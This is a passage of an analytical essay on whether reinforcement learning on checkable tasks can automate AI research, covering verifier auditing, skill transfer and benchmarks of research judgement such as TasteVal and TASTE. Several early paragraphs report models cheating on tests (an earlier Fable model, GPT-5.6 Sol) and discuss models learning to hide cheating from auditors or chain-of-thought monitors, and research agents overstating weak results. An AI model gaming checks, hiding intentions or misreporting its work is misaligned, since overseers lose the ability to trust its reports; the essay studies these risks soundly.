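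TasteVal's auditor, based on Claude Opus 5.5, can read the task and all the transcripts and logs. Jaffe and Sherburn, who built TasteVal, report that the auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. This is encouraging, especially since an earlier Fable model cheated persistently in Fulcrum's test. But people checked only the submissions the auditor flagged, so any cheating it missed would not appear in the figures. Jaffe and Sherburn also attribute the result partly to careful prompts and task design, which included having people and AI try to break each task.

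TasteVal also didn't train the models on the auditor's verdicts. If a company does, the auditor becomes part of the verifier, and its mistakes become more common for the same reason as before. Suppose the accepted data contains 10 correct programs and 10 tricks, and the auditor catches nine of the tricks. The share of correct programs rises from 50% to 91%. But the auditor can't recognise the remaining trick, and the next round of training will make it more common.

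METR raises a similar concern about concealment. OpenAI doesn't train its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, because that could teach them to hide their intentions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If later models appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. So a company needs some audits whose results never affect training.

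Verifiers also need auditing. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed in a recent round of reviews, and lacked the information to judge four others. Outsiders can examine public benchmarks, but rarely a company's private RL environments. However, OpenAI says that flaws in tests have recently become easier to detect.

### Is checking still cheap?

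For code, auditing adds little to the cost because only accepted attempts need it. Suppose an attempt costs $1, a unit test costs one cent, and an audit costs $1. If the tests accept all correct work and 2% of wrong work, auditing raises the cost of a correct example from $10.10 to $11.28 when 10% of attempts are correct, and from $101 to about $104 when 1% are correct.

Repeating experiments costs much more. In the same example, the careful check with 16 runs per method needed about 400 training runs for each real improvement it accepted. That comes to $800 for 30-minute fine-tuning runs at $2 each, and about $53 million for training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. A company could therefore afford well-checked data from small experiments, but at large scale it would have to reserve repeated runs for a few of its best ideas.

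The remedies also take people's time. Each TasteVal task took an average of 30 hours to design and build. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for expert salaries, that is about $3,600 per task, or less than $4 per attempt if models attempt it 1,000 times. Building 10,000 such tasks would take about 150 working years and cost $36 million, which a leading AI company could easily pay. But in TasteVal's main experiment, models made only about 950 attempts across all eight tasks, and they weren't training on them. An RL environment may have to withstand far more attempts from a model that gets better at finding its flaws.

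These remedies also do little when the score measures the wrong thing. Hidden tests, repeated runs and an honest agent would all have confirmed that the code in METR's study passed its tests. METR had to pay maintainers to read the code to find out that half of it wasn't good enough to merge, but the maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted.

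## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest of research?

The argument's fourth premise is that training on checkable tasks makes a model better at AI research as a whole. This could be false even if every check were easy to run and impossible to fool. RLVR might only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Or it might teach new skills that help on tasks with a verifier but not with choosing experiments or interpreting their results.

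### Does RLVR add skills or only make them reliable?

Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@k. They let a model attempt a problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. For a problem with solve rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

They then average this over many problems. The measure shows how reliable a model is when k = 1, and roughly which problems it can solve at all when k is large.

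Suppose a base model (one that has had no RL) solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves 80 of them 60% of the time and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 48%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model solves about 99% of the problems and the trained model only 80%. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

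Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of university-level problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In another comparison, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve every problem the RL-trained model could, plus four more. The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

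A base model can also score well at large k by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes and found that most of those problems had at least one sound solution. They also saw the same pattern in code, where a lucky guess seldom passes the tests. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an AIME attempt only if its answer was right and a grading model accepted its reasoning. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model even at 1,024 attempts.

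Another reply is that the RL runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, covering logic puzzles, science and instruction-following as well as maths and code. Its average score rose by roughly 15 points on maths, and from about 4% to 59% on logic puzzles. On one kind of planning puzzle absent from the training data, the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model often succeeded. With many attempts allowed, the gains were biggest where the starting model had been weakest. On some maths problems, where it was already strong, pass@128 stayed the same or fell.

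Longer training didn't settle the matter. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, included the ProRL model in their tests and found that RLVR generally cost models more solutions than it added. Two controlled studies are more informative about when new skills appear:

- Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model some simple, made-up operations on text. RL on problems that combined two of them taught it to handle longer combinations it had never seen. Fine-tuning on the same problems did not.
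- Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose families of programming problems that a model could not solve in any of a large number of attempts. They began by giving partial credit, and after a long period with almost no reward the model suddenly reached near-perfect accuracy.

The second study also shows that partial credit lets RLVR start learning a task with a solve rate of zero, which it otherwise can't do. A program that passes three tests out of ten, for example, gives the model something to improve on. Many research tasks offer no partial credit, because a badly designed experiment doesn't yield part of the information a good one would.

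As of late 2026, this evidence suggests that RLVR can add skills but often doesn't. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used small models with fully controlled training data. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. That would explain why models show no new ability on maths problems they had nearly mastered, but do on unfamiliar puzzles. It also fits the argument that overtraining hides some of RLVR's gains. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's best.

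The dispute also matters less for AI research than it might seem, because success on long tasks depends heavily on reliability. If a project takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole project 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 61%. RLVR could produce this improvement without teaching the model any new step. But the model has to be able to do every step at least occasionally, including the ones that need judgement, and something has to make the judgement steps more reliable too.

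### Does training on maths and code help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Most of the models that had improved at maths had improved little in other areas. The researchers then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model in two ways, using only maths problems. RL improved the model's reasoning in other subjects and left its general abilities mostly intact. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model made the model worse at ordinary tasks such as following instructions. So how a company uses its verified data affects how far the gains spread, and RLVR seems to be the safer choice.

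Other experiments found narrower transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared many RL-trained models with their base models, and also trained models on one subject at a time. Gains were large on tasks like the training tasks but inconsistent elsewhere, and could vanish in subjects that needed a different kind of reasoning. Sun and colleagues similarly found that, within programming, their models could recombine learned skills but remained weak on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

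Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that transfer depends on what the model learned in pretraining. They collected 92,000 checkable problems from six areas and trained models on different combinations. Models got better at maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when the RL problems came from other areas. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, which are rarer, they needed RL problems from the same area. Similarly, in the study of made-up operations, the skill of combining operations transferred to a different task only if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

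If this holds more widely, it weakens the fourth premise. Research judgement seldom appears in published papers, so it resembles the rare areas more than maths, and RL on code would improve it only a little. But this extrapolates from puzzles to something much less well defined. These studies mostly measured transfer to other tasks with known answers, because researchers can score those easily. A model's skills might transfer well between two kinds of exam question but badly to a research project. It might also learn habits from long coding tasks, such as checking its own assumptions, that no exam would detect.

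### Are models improving at open-ended work?

Evaluators have started to test the harder kind of transfer directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's latest results for public models. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

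Models can improve at a task and still do it badly. In one of METR's tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of AI research. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

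Ten days before METR published these results, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them helped lead. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and more money for chips. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

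The agents did all of the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those in the original papers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers found many of the faults that people later pointed out, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

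Two papers are a small sample, because a system that produced an acceptable paper 30% of the time would fail twice in a row about half the time. The low scores make the result more convincing than two narrow rejections would. GPT-5.6 Sol also made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

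METR's findings and the "growing chasm" claim are compatible. Suppose performance on checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, while performance on open-ended tasks doubles every 7.2 months, or about threefold a year. Open-ended performance would be improving very quickly, but the ratio between the two would still roughly triple every year. METR's findings would contradict the claim only if open-ended performance were improving at least as fast as performance on checkable tasks.

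The claim that the gap is growing has less support than the claim that it exists. The two rejected papers show a gap at one moment, but showing a trend requires at least two measurements on a common scale. Open-ended work rarely has such a scale, because going from a useless evaluation design to a nearly useful one might be a large improvement that no grader records.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies with lengths extrapolated from METR's results and a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October, which is some evidence that the gap is widening.

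These ratios look less dramatic as delays. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's current rate. If real work followed benchmarks with a constant delay, the ratio would stay the same, so the slower growth is the more important finding. But the data cover only four months at one company, and Naam compared real work with an extrapolation rather than with METR's own measurements. Real work is also messier than a benchmark in ways unrelated to research judgement.

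Messiness alone doesn't stop current agents. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports an earlier test in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, after it forgot where some credentials were stored. The task was messy but had a clear end, because Apple either publishes an app or doesn't. The research projects had no such end, and the agents working on them were bad at recognising when they had answered the question. This comparison suggests that the lack of a clear measure of success matters more than messiness, though publishing a simple app is also easier than writing a good paper.

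OpenAI divides its own work in much the same way. In September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### What Reed and Davidson infer

Reed thinks transfer is weak, judging by how companies build RL environments. If one environment made a model better at many things, companies wouldn't need a week of an engineer's time to fix each failure. Reed quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says that larger models used to bring bundles of new abilities, whereas "now we put in the work to unlock each one." Reed adds that companies have every reason to demonstrate broad transfer from RL, but he hasn't seen them do so convincingly. When Patel pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,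 on this point, Amodei compared RL with the early years of pretraining, when models began to generalise as their data became broader. Reed finds that analogy weak.

Reed's inference is reasonable but has two problems. First, engineers build environments for the failures that remain. If training on one task had also fixed 50 others, those 50 would never have been on their list, so the remaining failures would look like separate problems however much transfer there was. Second, environments are cheap for a leading company, so it might pay for one to fix an important weakness even if general training would eventually have fixed it. The practice of building environments therefore shows that transfer is incomplete, but we can't use it to estimate how much transfer there is.

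People who expect skills to transfer also make a loose argument from history. In a 2025 comment thread on the AI newsletter Interconnects, one reader argued that many of AI's current abilities come from "reasonably far generalization" and that this would probably continue. The post's author replied that models' progress in some areas doesn't necessarily improve their scientific reasoning or intuition. Much of the earlier generalisation came from pretraining on very varied text, so it is only indirect evidence about whether skills from RL on code and maths will carry over.

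Davidson mostly accepts Reed's premise. He writes in the Forethought essay that generalisation from RL "still seems to be fairly limited". If that continues, he thinks companies may have to construct data for most parts of AI research, perhaps by recording researchers' screens or building environments for the whole range of research tasks.

Davidson's more optimistic point is that companies can see where their models fail and build tasks to fix those failures. He is writing about the software intelligence explosion, when AI is already about as good at AI research as people are and can do much of the task-building. Before then, companies can see their own research just as well but depend more on scarce human experts. Reed makes a similar exception for coding, where he says Anthropic benefits from being its own customer, so Davidson and Reed disagree less about AI research than their titles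 suggest.

Weak transfer between skills wouldn't by itself make training unaffordable. Even if AI research involved a million separate skills, and each needed its own environment that took an engineer a week to build, the total cost would be about $20 billion at $1 million per engineer-year. That is around three times what AI companies now pay data vendors each year. If each environment also fixed weaknesses in nine other skills, the cost would fall to $2 billion. The harder problem is that some weaknesses can't be turned into tasks a computer can score.

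Some of the agents' failures in the two research projects would be easier to fix with training than others. The agents ignored limits on paper length and instructions about how often to get reviews, and a program could check whether they followed both. They also failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. A company could build training tasks for this from old projects in which its researchers know which approaches failed. The agents' poor sense of what makes a result worth publishing would be much harder to fix, because a company would need a trustworthy way to score that judgement.

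### What evidence would separate them

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, has since moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research sooner. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which he takes to show that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. That is important evidence about how useful AI already is, but it doesn't show that skills have transferred. AI could double the pace by doing half of the work instantly and not helping with the rest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from faster engineering.

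A company could measure transfer directly by leaving something out. It would train one copy of a model on environments for every research skill it can cover except one, such as noticing that an experiment can't answer its question, and train a second copy on all of them. Experts would then grade both copies on that skill in new projects, without knowing which copy had done the work:

transfer = gain without training on the skill / gain with training on the skill

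Each gain is the improvement over the model before either kind of training. A result near 1 would mean that the model acquires nearly all of the skill from training on the others, and Reed's inference would be wrong for AI research. A result near 0 would confirm that transfer is weak, which Davidson already considers plausible. The company would need to repeat the test with several skills, since some probably transfer much better than others.

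If transfer is weak, the size of the second copy's gain matters most. Davidson's view predicts that the model will also improve in new research projects once a company has identified a weakness and built tasks for it. If Reed's worry about models that improve only on benchmarks also applies to AI research, scores on the new tasks will rise while the projects stay about as bad as before.

Outsiders can run a rougher version of this test. Kirgis and colleagues published their list of failures in August 2026 and plan to repeat the study with newer models and more papers. If later agents follow the instructions and spend their budgets but still produce papers that experts reject for the same weak reasoning, companies will have fixed the failures that are easy to check and missed the ones that matter most. If the reasoning improves too, the cause could be transfer, training environments built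 for those failures, or better pretraining. It will be harder to tell which, because companies don't usually disclose which tasks they trained on.

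## Can research judgement be measured?

Jaffe and Sherburn call research judgement "research taste", and divide it into choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another, so each needs its own test, and each test needs a verifier.

Researchers have tried measuring research judgement against realised outcomes (what happened when somebody ran the experiment), expert preference (which option experienced researchers favor) and later reception (which ideas the field went on to pursue). The table shows roughly how well each works.

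| | Realised outcomes | Expert preference | Later reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Known only for projects that somebody carries out, and hard to compare | Quick to collect, but experts often disagree | Slow, and favors popular topics |
| Designing experiments | Good, if the problem comes with a score | Usable, but experts may misjudge what will work | Weak, since papers seldom record rejected designs |
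| Interpreting results | Good, if somebody repeats or extends the experiment | Usable, if experts can see all the runs | Slow, and many results never get a second look |

Project results are usually the best evidence of research judgement because they depend least on anyone's opinion. But a team learns the results only of the projects it carries out, and it may have no common scale for comparing them. Public leaderboards provide a common scale where many researchers have worked on the same benchmark. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) presents 11,488 pairs of research ideas, each labelled with the idea that scored higher. These labels can't show whether the benchmark was worth working on.

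### Designing experiments

TasteVal, from October 2026, measures experimental taste, which is skill at designing experiments and interpreting their results for a given problem. Its eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and modelling human preferences.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one unused task. It gives the researcher about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and the researcher has to pick 500 million of them to train a small model. The aim is for the model to predict good-quality text in all nine languages as well as possible. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so one decision is how often to repeat the Zulu text.

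The model under test designs experiments and describes them in words, but writes none of the code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The model then designs its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours have passed. Since every model works with the same coding agent, differences in score should come mostly from the choice of experiments. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, it scored about the same as when it directed a separate coder, so the split doesn't seem to distort the results much.

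For comparison, 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and budget. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score

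Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert's attempt ends lower after 40 hours, and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2, as if the model's judgement had doubled the chip's speed. If the model's attempt ends lower after 40 hours, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over six attempts per task and then over tasks. They compare the newest and oldest models with another model of similar ability, and convert the result into human terms.

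The table shows some of the results. The last column compares final scores, regardless of how much compute a model used. On its scale, a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
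| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts even though its average attempt was compared with the best human attempt. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier.

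Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before then. Final scores have doubled much more slowly, every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

The two trends can differ this much because extra compute brings diminishing gains. If doubling the compute raised the final score by only 10%, then a model that scored 10% higher by choosing better experiments would gain as much as it would from twice the compute. Similarly, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 corresponds to matching the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours, yet its final scores were only 14% above the experts'. So models are rapidly getting faster at reaching a good result, but their best results are improving much more slowly. Forecasts of AI improving AI depend heavily on which of these two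 trends they use.

### When the score is hidden

TasteVal's tasks are deliberately easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. The model also sees a validation score that closely tracks the final one. By contrast, researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress, which may be a bad one.

To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without the validation data, validation scores or scoring function. The model knew its work would be scored, but not how. Claude Opus 5's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores and would probably have done worse without them too.

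Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test, and scores on that test often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good test is part of research judgement, and Opus 5, the newer model, seems better at it.

If hiding the score does halve the multiplier, the effect is modest, because models would make up for it in about three months at the current rate of improvement. The two models also lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden. But even in these versions, somebody had already chosen the goal and how to score it. The models had to guess the measure, which is easier than deciding what is worth measuring.

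### Is this taste or just optimisation?

One could object that TasteVal measures optimisation, meaning skill at pushing a number up by trying variations, and that taste is something else. Jaffe and Sherburn provide most of the evidence for this objection themselves. They had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- *tuned*, which follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings;
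- *composed*, which combines published methods in a new way;
- *modified*, which changes the structure of at least one published method;
- *invented*, which has at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts, including those the models had tried and dropped. Better attempts contained more composed and modified work, but Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress so far has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and might slow if further gains need new ideas. Similarly, models that had to invent a training method in InnovationEval mostly fell back on older ones.

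However, none of the human submissions counted as invented either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. If this is mere optimisation, experienced researchers also do it when they have 40 GPU-hours and a clear target. Clark argues that most AI research is work like this, and if he's right, doing it better than experts is valuable.

The objection is right about TasteVal's scope, but the result still matters, because it takes judgement to decide which of a hundred possible changes to try next when each try uses hours of computing. But the results don't show whether models are worse than people at having new ideas, because no person or model had one. A task that needed a new idea might give a very different ranking.

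### Interpreting results

TasteVal combines designing experiments with interpreting them, but the transcripts suggest that models are weaker at interpretation. Jaffe and Sherburn found that in the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

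The experts also changed course more readily. They usually tested one change per experiment and cancelled about five experiments per attempt. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and cancelled fewer than one experiment per attempt, usually because of a bug.

Fable 5.1 still got a higher average multiplier than the experts, probably because TasteVal's scores have little noise. On noisier problems, the same habit would produce many false discoveries. A company could check for the habit automatically by counting repeated runs, but it's harder to check whether a model draws the right conclusion from them.

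One way to measure research judgement is to ask for predictions, since a researcher who has understood past experiments should be able to predict the result of the next one. For each of 1,173 experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a description of the experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and asked for the new score. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores, so an error of 1 means the prediction missed by as much as scores usually moved.

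Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation alone would give even a perfect forecaster an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between these figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030. The compute multiplier is improving much faster, so models seem to be getting better at research more quickly than at predicting experimental results.

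Thinking for longer may help. In one test, Opus 5 wasn't allowed to sit idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens of reasoning. It began to write down numerical predictions before experiments and to list the results that would make it stop one early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

### Do experts agree on which problems matter?

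Choosing problems is harder to test because there is often no outcome to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic published in August, instead tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. (It is unrelated to TasteVal.)

Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The researchers' initial preferences agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

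To get usable labels, they kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agreed with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. Fable 5 did best of the models, at 60%. The other leading models they tested, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance.

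Agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers agree 53% of the time, each picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. With 77% agreement, that rises to about 87%. So a single researcher's first impression would contain only a little information. On the same assumptions, Fable 5 would have picked the better proposal about 64% of the time, and a model with perfect judgement would have scored only 87% on the benchmark. These figures depend on the researchers making independent mistakes. If they all share a mistaken view about which kind of research works, they can agree often and still be wrong.

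Discussion can remove only some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal, 23% to different expectations about what would work, and 21% to weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. An experiment might settle a dispute about what will work, but it can't settle how much importance should count against tractability.

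The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also less clear than it looks. The filter kept the pairs people were most confident about, and the models could not discuss their answers with anyone. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Part of the gap comes from one bias. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question about safety research. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 of 92 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse than chance on the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. Models seem to have favored whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on that. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. This looks more like a habit of following instructions too eagerly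 than a lack of research judgement, so it may be fairly easy to fix.

The human labels have limits too. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in safety research, and spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A research leader deciding how to spend a year and millions of dollars would think much longer. We don't know whether more careful experts would agree more often or just hold their different views more firmly.

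### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a problem. A researcher whose training run keeps crashing has to decide what to look at next, and makes many such decisions in a day. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports a test of these decisions using real work sessions between Anthropic researchers and Claude.

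Anthropic picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. The judge favored Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

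Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these numbers don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a model won 64% of the time when the researcher had gone wrong and 20% of the time otherwise, it would win half of all comparisons only if researchers went wrong in about 68% of their decisions. That seems unlikely for experienced researchers.

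Still, the improvement from 51% to 64% is informative because both models were tested on the same selection of moments. The main weakness is the judge. It had information that the researcher's choice had led nowhere, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the suggestion could easily look better. A Claude judge may also be biased toward the way Claude models reason.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by carrying out every option. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold, and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. A coding agent then ran all the experiments, including those ranked last, and three other AI agents judged which results were most valuable.

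The models were much better at proposing worthwhile experiments than at picking the best of their own ideas. The judges considered 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment it had written down first did about as well. The difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15, so ranking may have added nothing.

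The models' forecasts were better than a simple base rate. Kanke measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, while always predicting the average pass rate from the other papers scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well as the model that had designed the experiments.

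Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, who might also struggle to rank five ideas of their own. The models also knew that every experiment would run, so they had less reason to rank carefully. Realised outcomes only partly replaced expert preference, because AI agents still had to judge which results were valuable.

### Judging ideas by what researchers did next

If experts disagree and outcomes need judging, one alternative is to check which ideas the field later took up. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature on four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in 2026.

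The human papers didn't often match one another either, so their rate of overlap served as the human level. On average the agents reached 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They matched human papers on the problem and the reason for studying it far more often than on the method. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Most of the models were small or fairly old, so this is weak evidence about today's leading models.

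A more basic problem is that selecting the model that best anticipated the literature would have meant picking the one whose proposals experts rated lowest. Eleven reviewers rated a sample of the proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, an old model, had matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest ratings of any model but had matched far fewer ideas.

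Matching had some value, since reviewers thought the proposals with no human counterpart were less likely to succeed than the others. But they recognised 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have affected their ratings. The human papers also had an advantage, because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail, while nobody had tested the proposals.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) criticise both kinds of verifier in *What Proves You Wrong*. They argue that open-ended judging of ideas depends too much on writing style and the order in which the judge sees them, and that comparison with a later paper rewards a model for recovering the one path that research happened to take. Their benchmark instead requires every proposal to name in advance the result that would prove it wrong. Comparisons of these proposals produced the same ranking of four leading models in all 10,000 random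 resamplings of the data.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, but requiring a proposal to name a result that would refute it is useful because it turns a vague idea into something an experiment can check. The requirement helps less with choosing a problem, since a proposal can meet it and still be about something nobody needs to know.

### Why the tests give different answers

The best model on TasteVal beats experts, while the best model on TASTE is well behind them. Opus 5 scored slightly above the expert baseline on TasteVal and close to chance on TASTE, so the difference isn't just because the two benchmarks tested different models.

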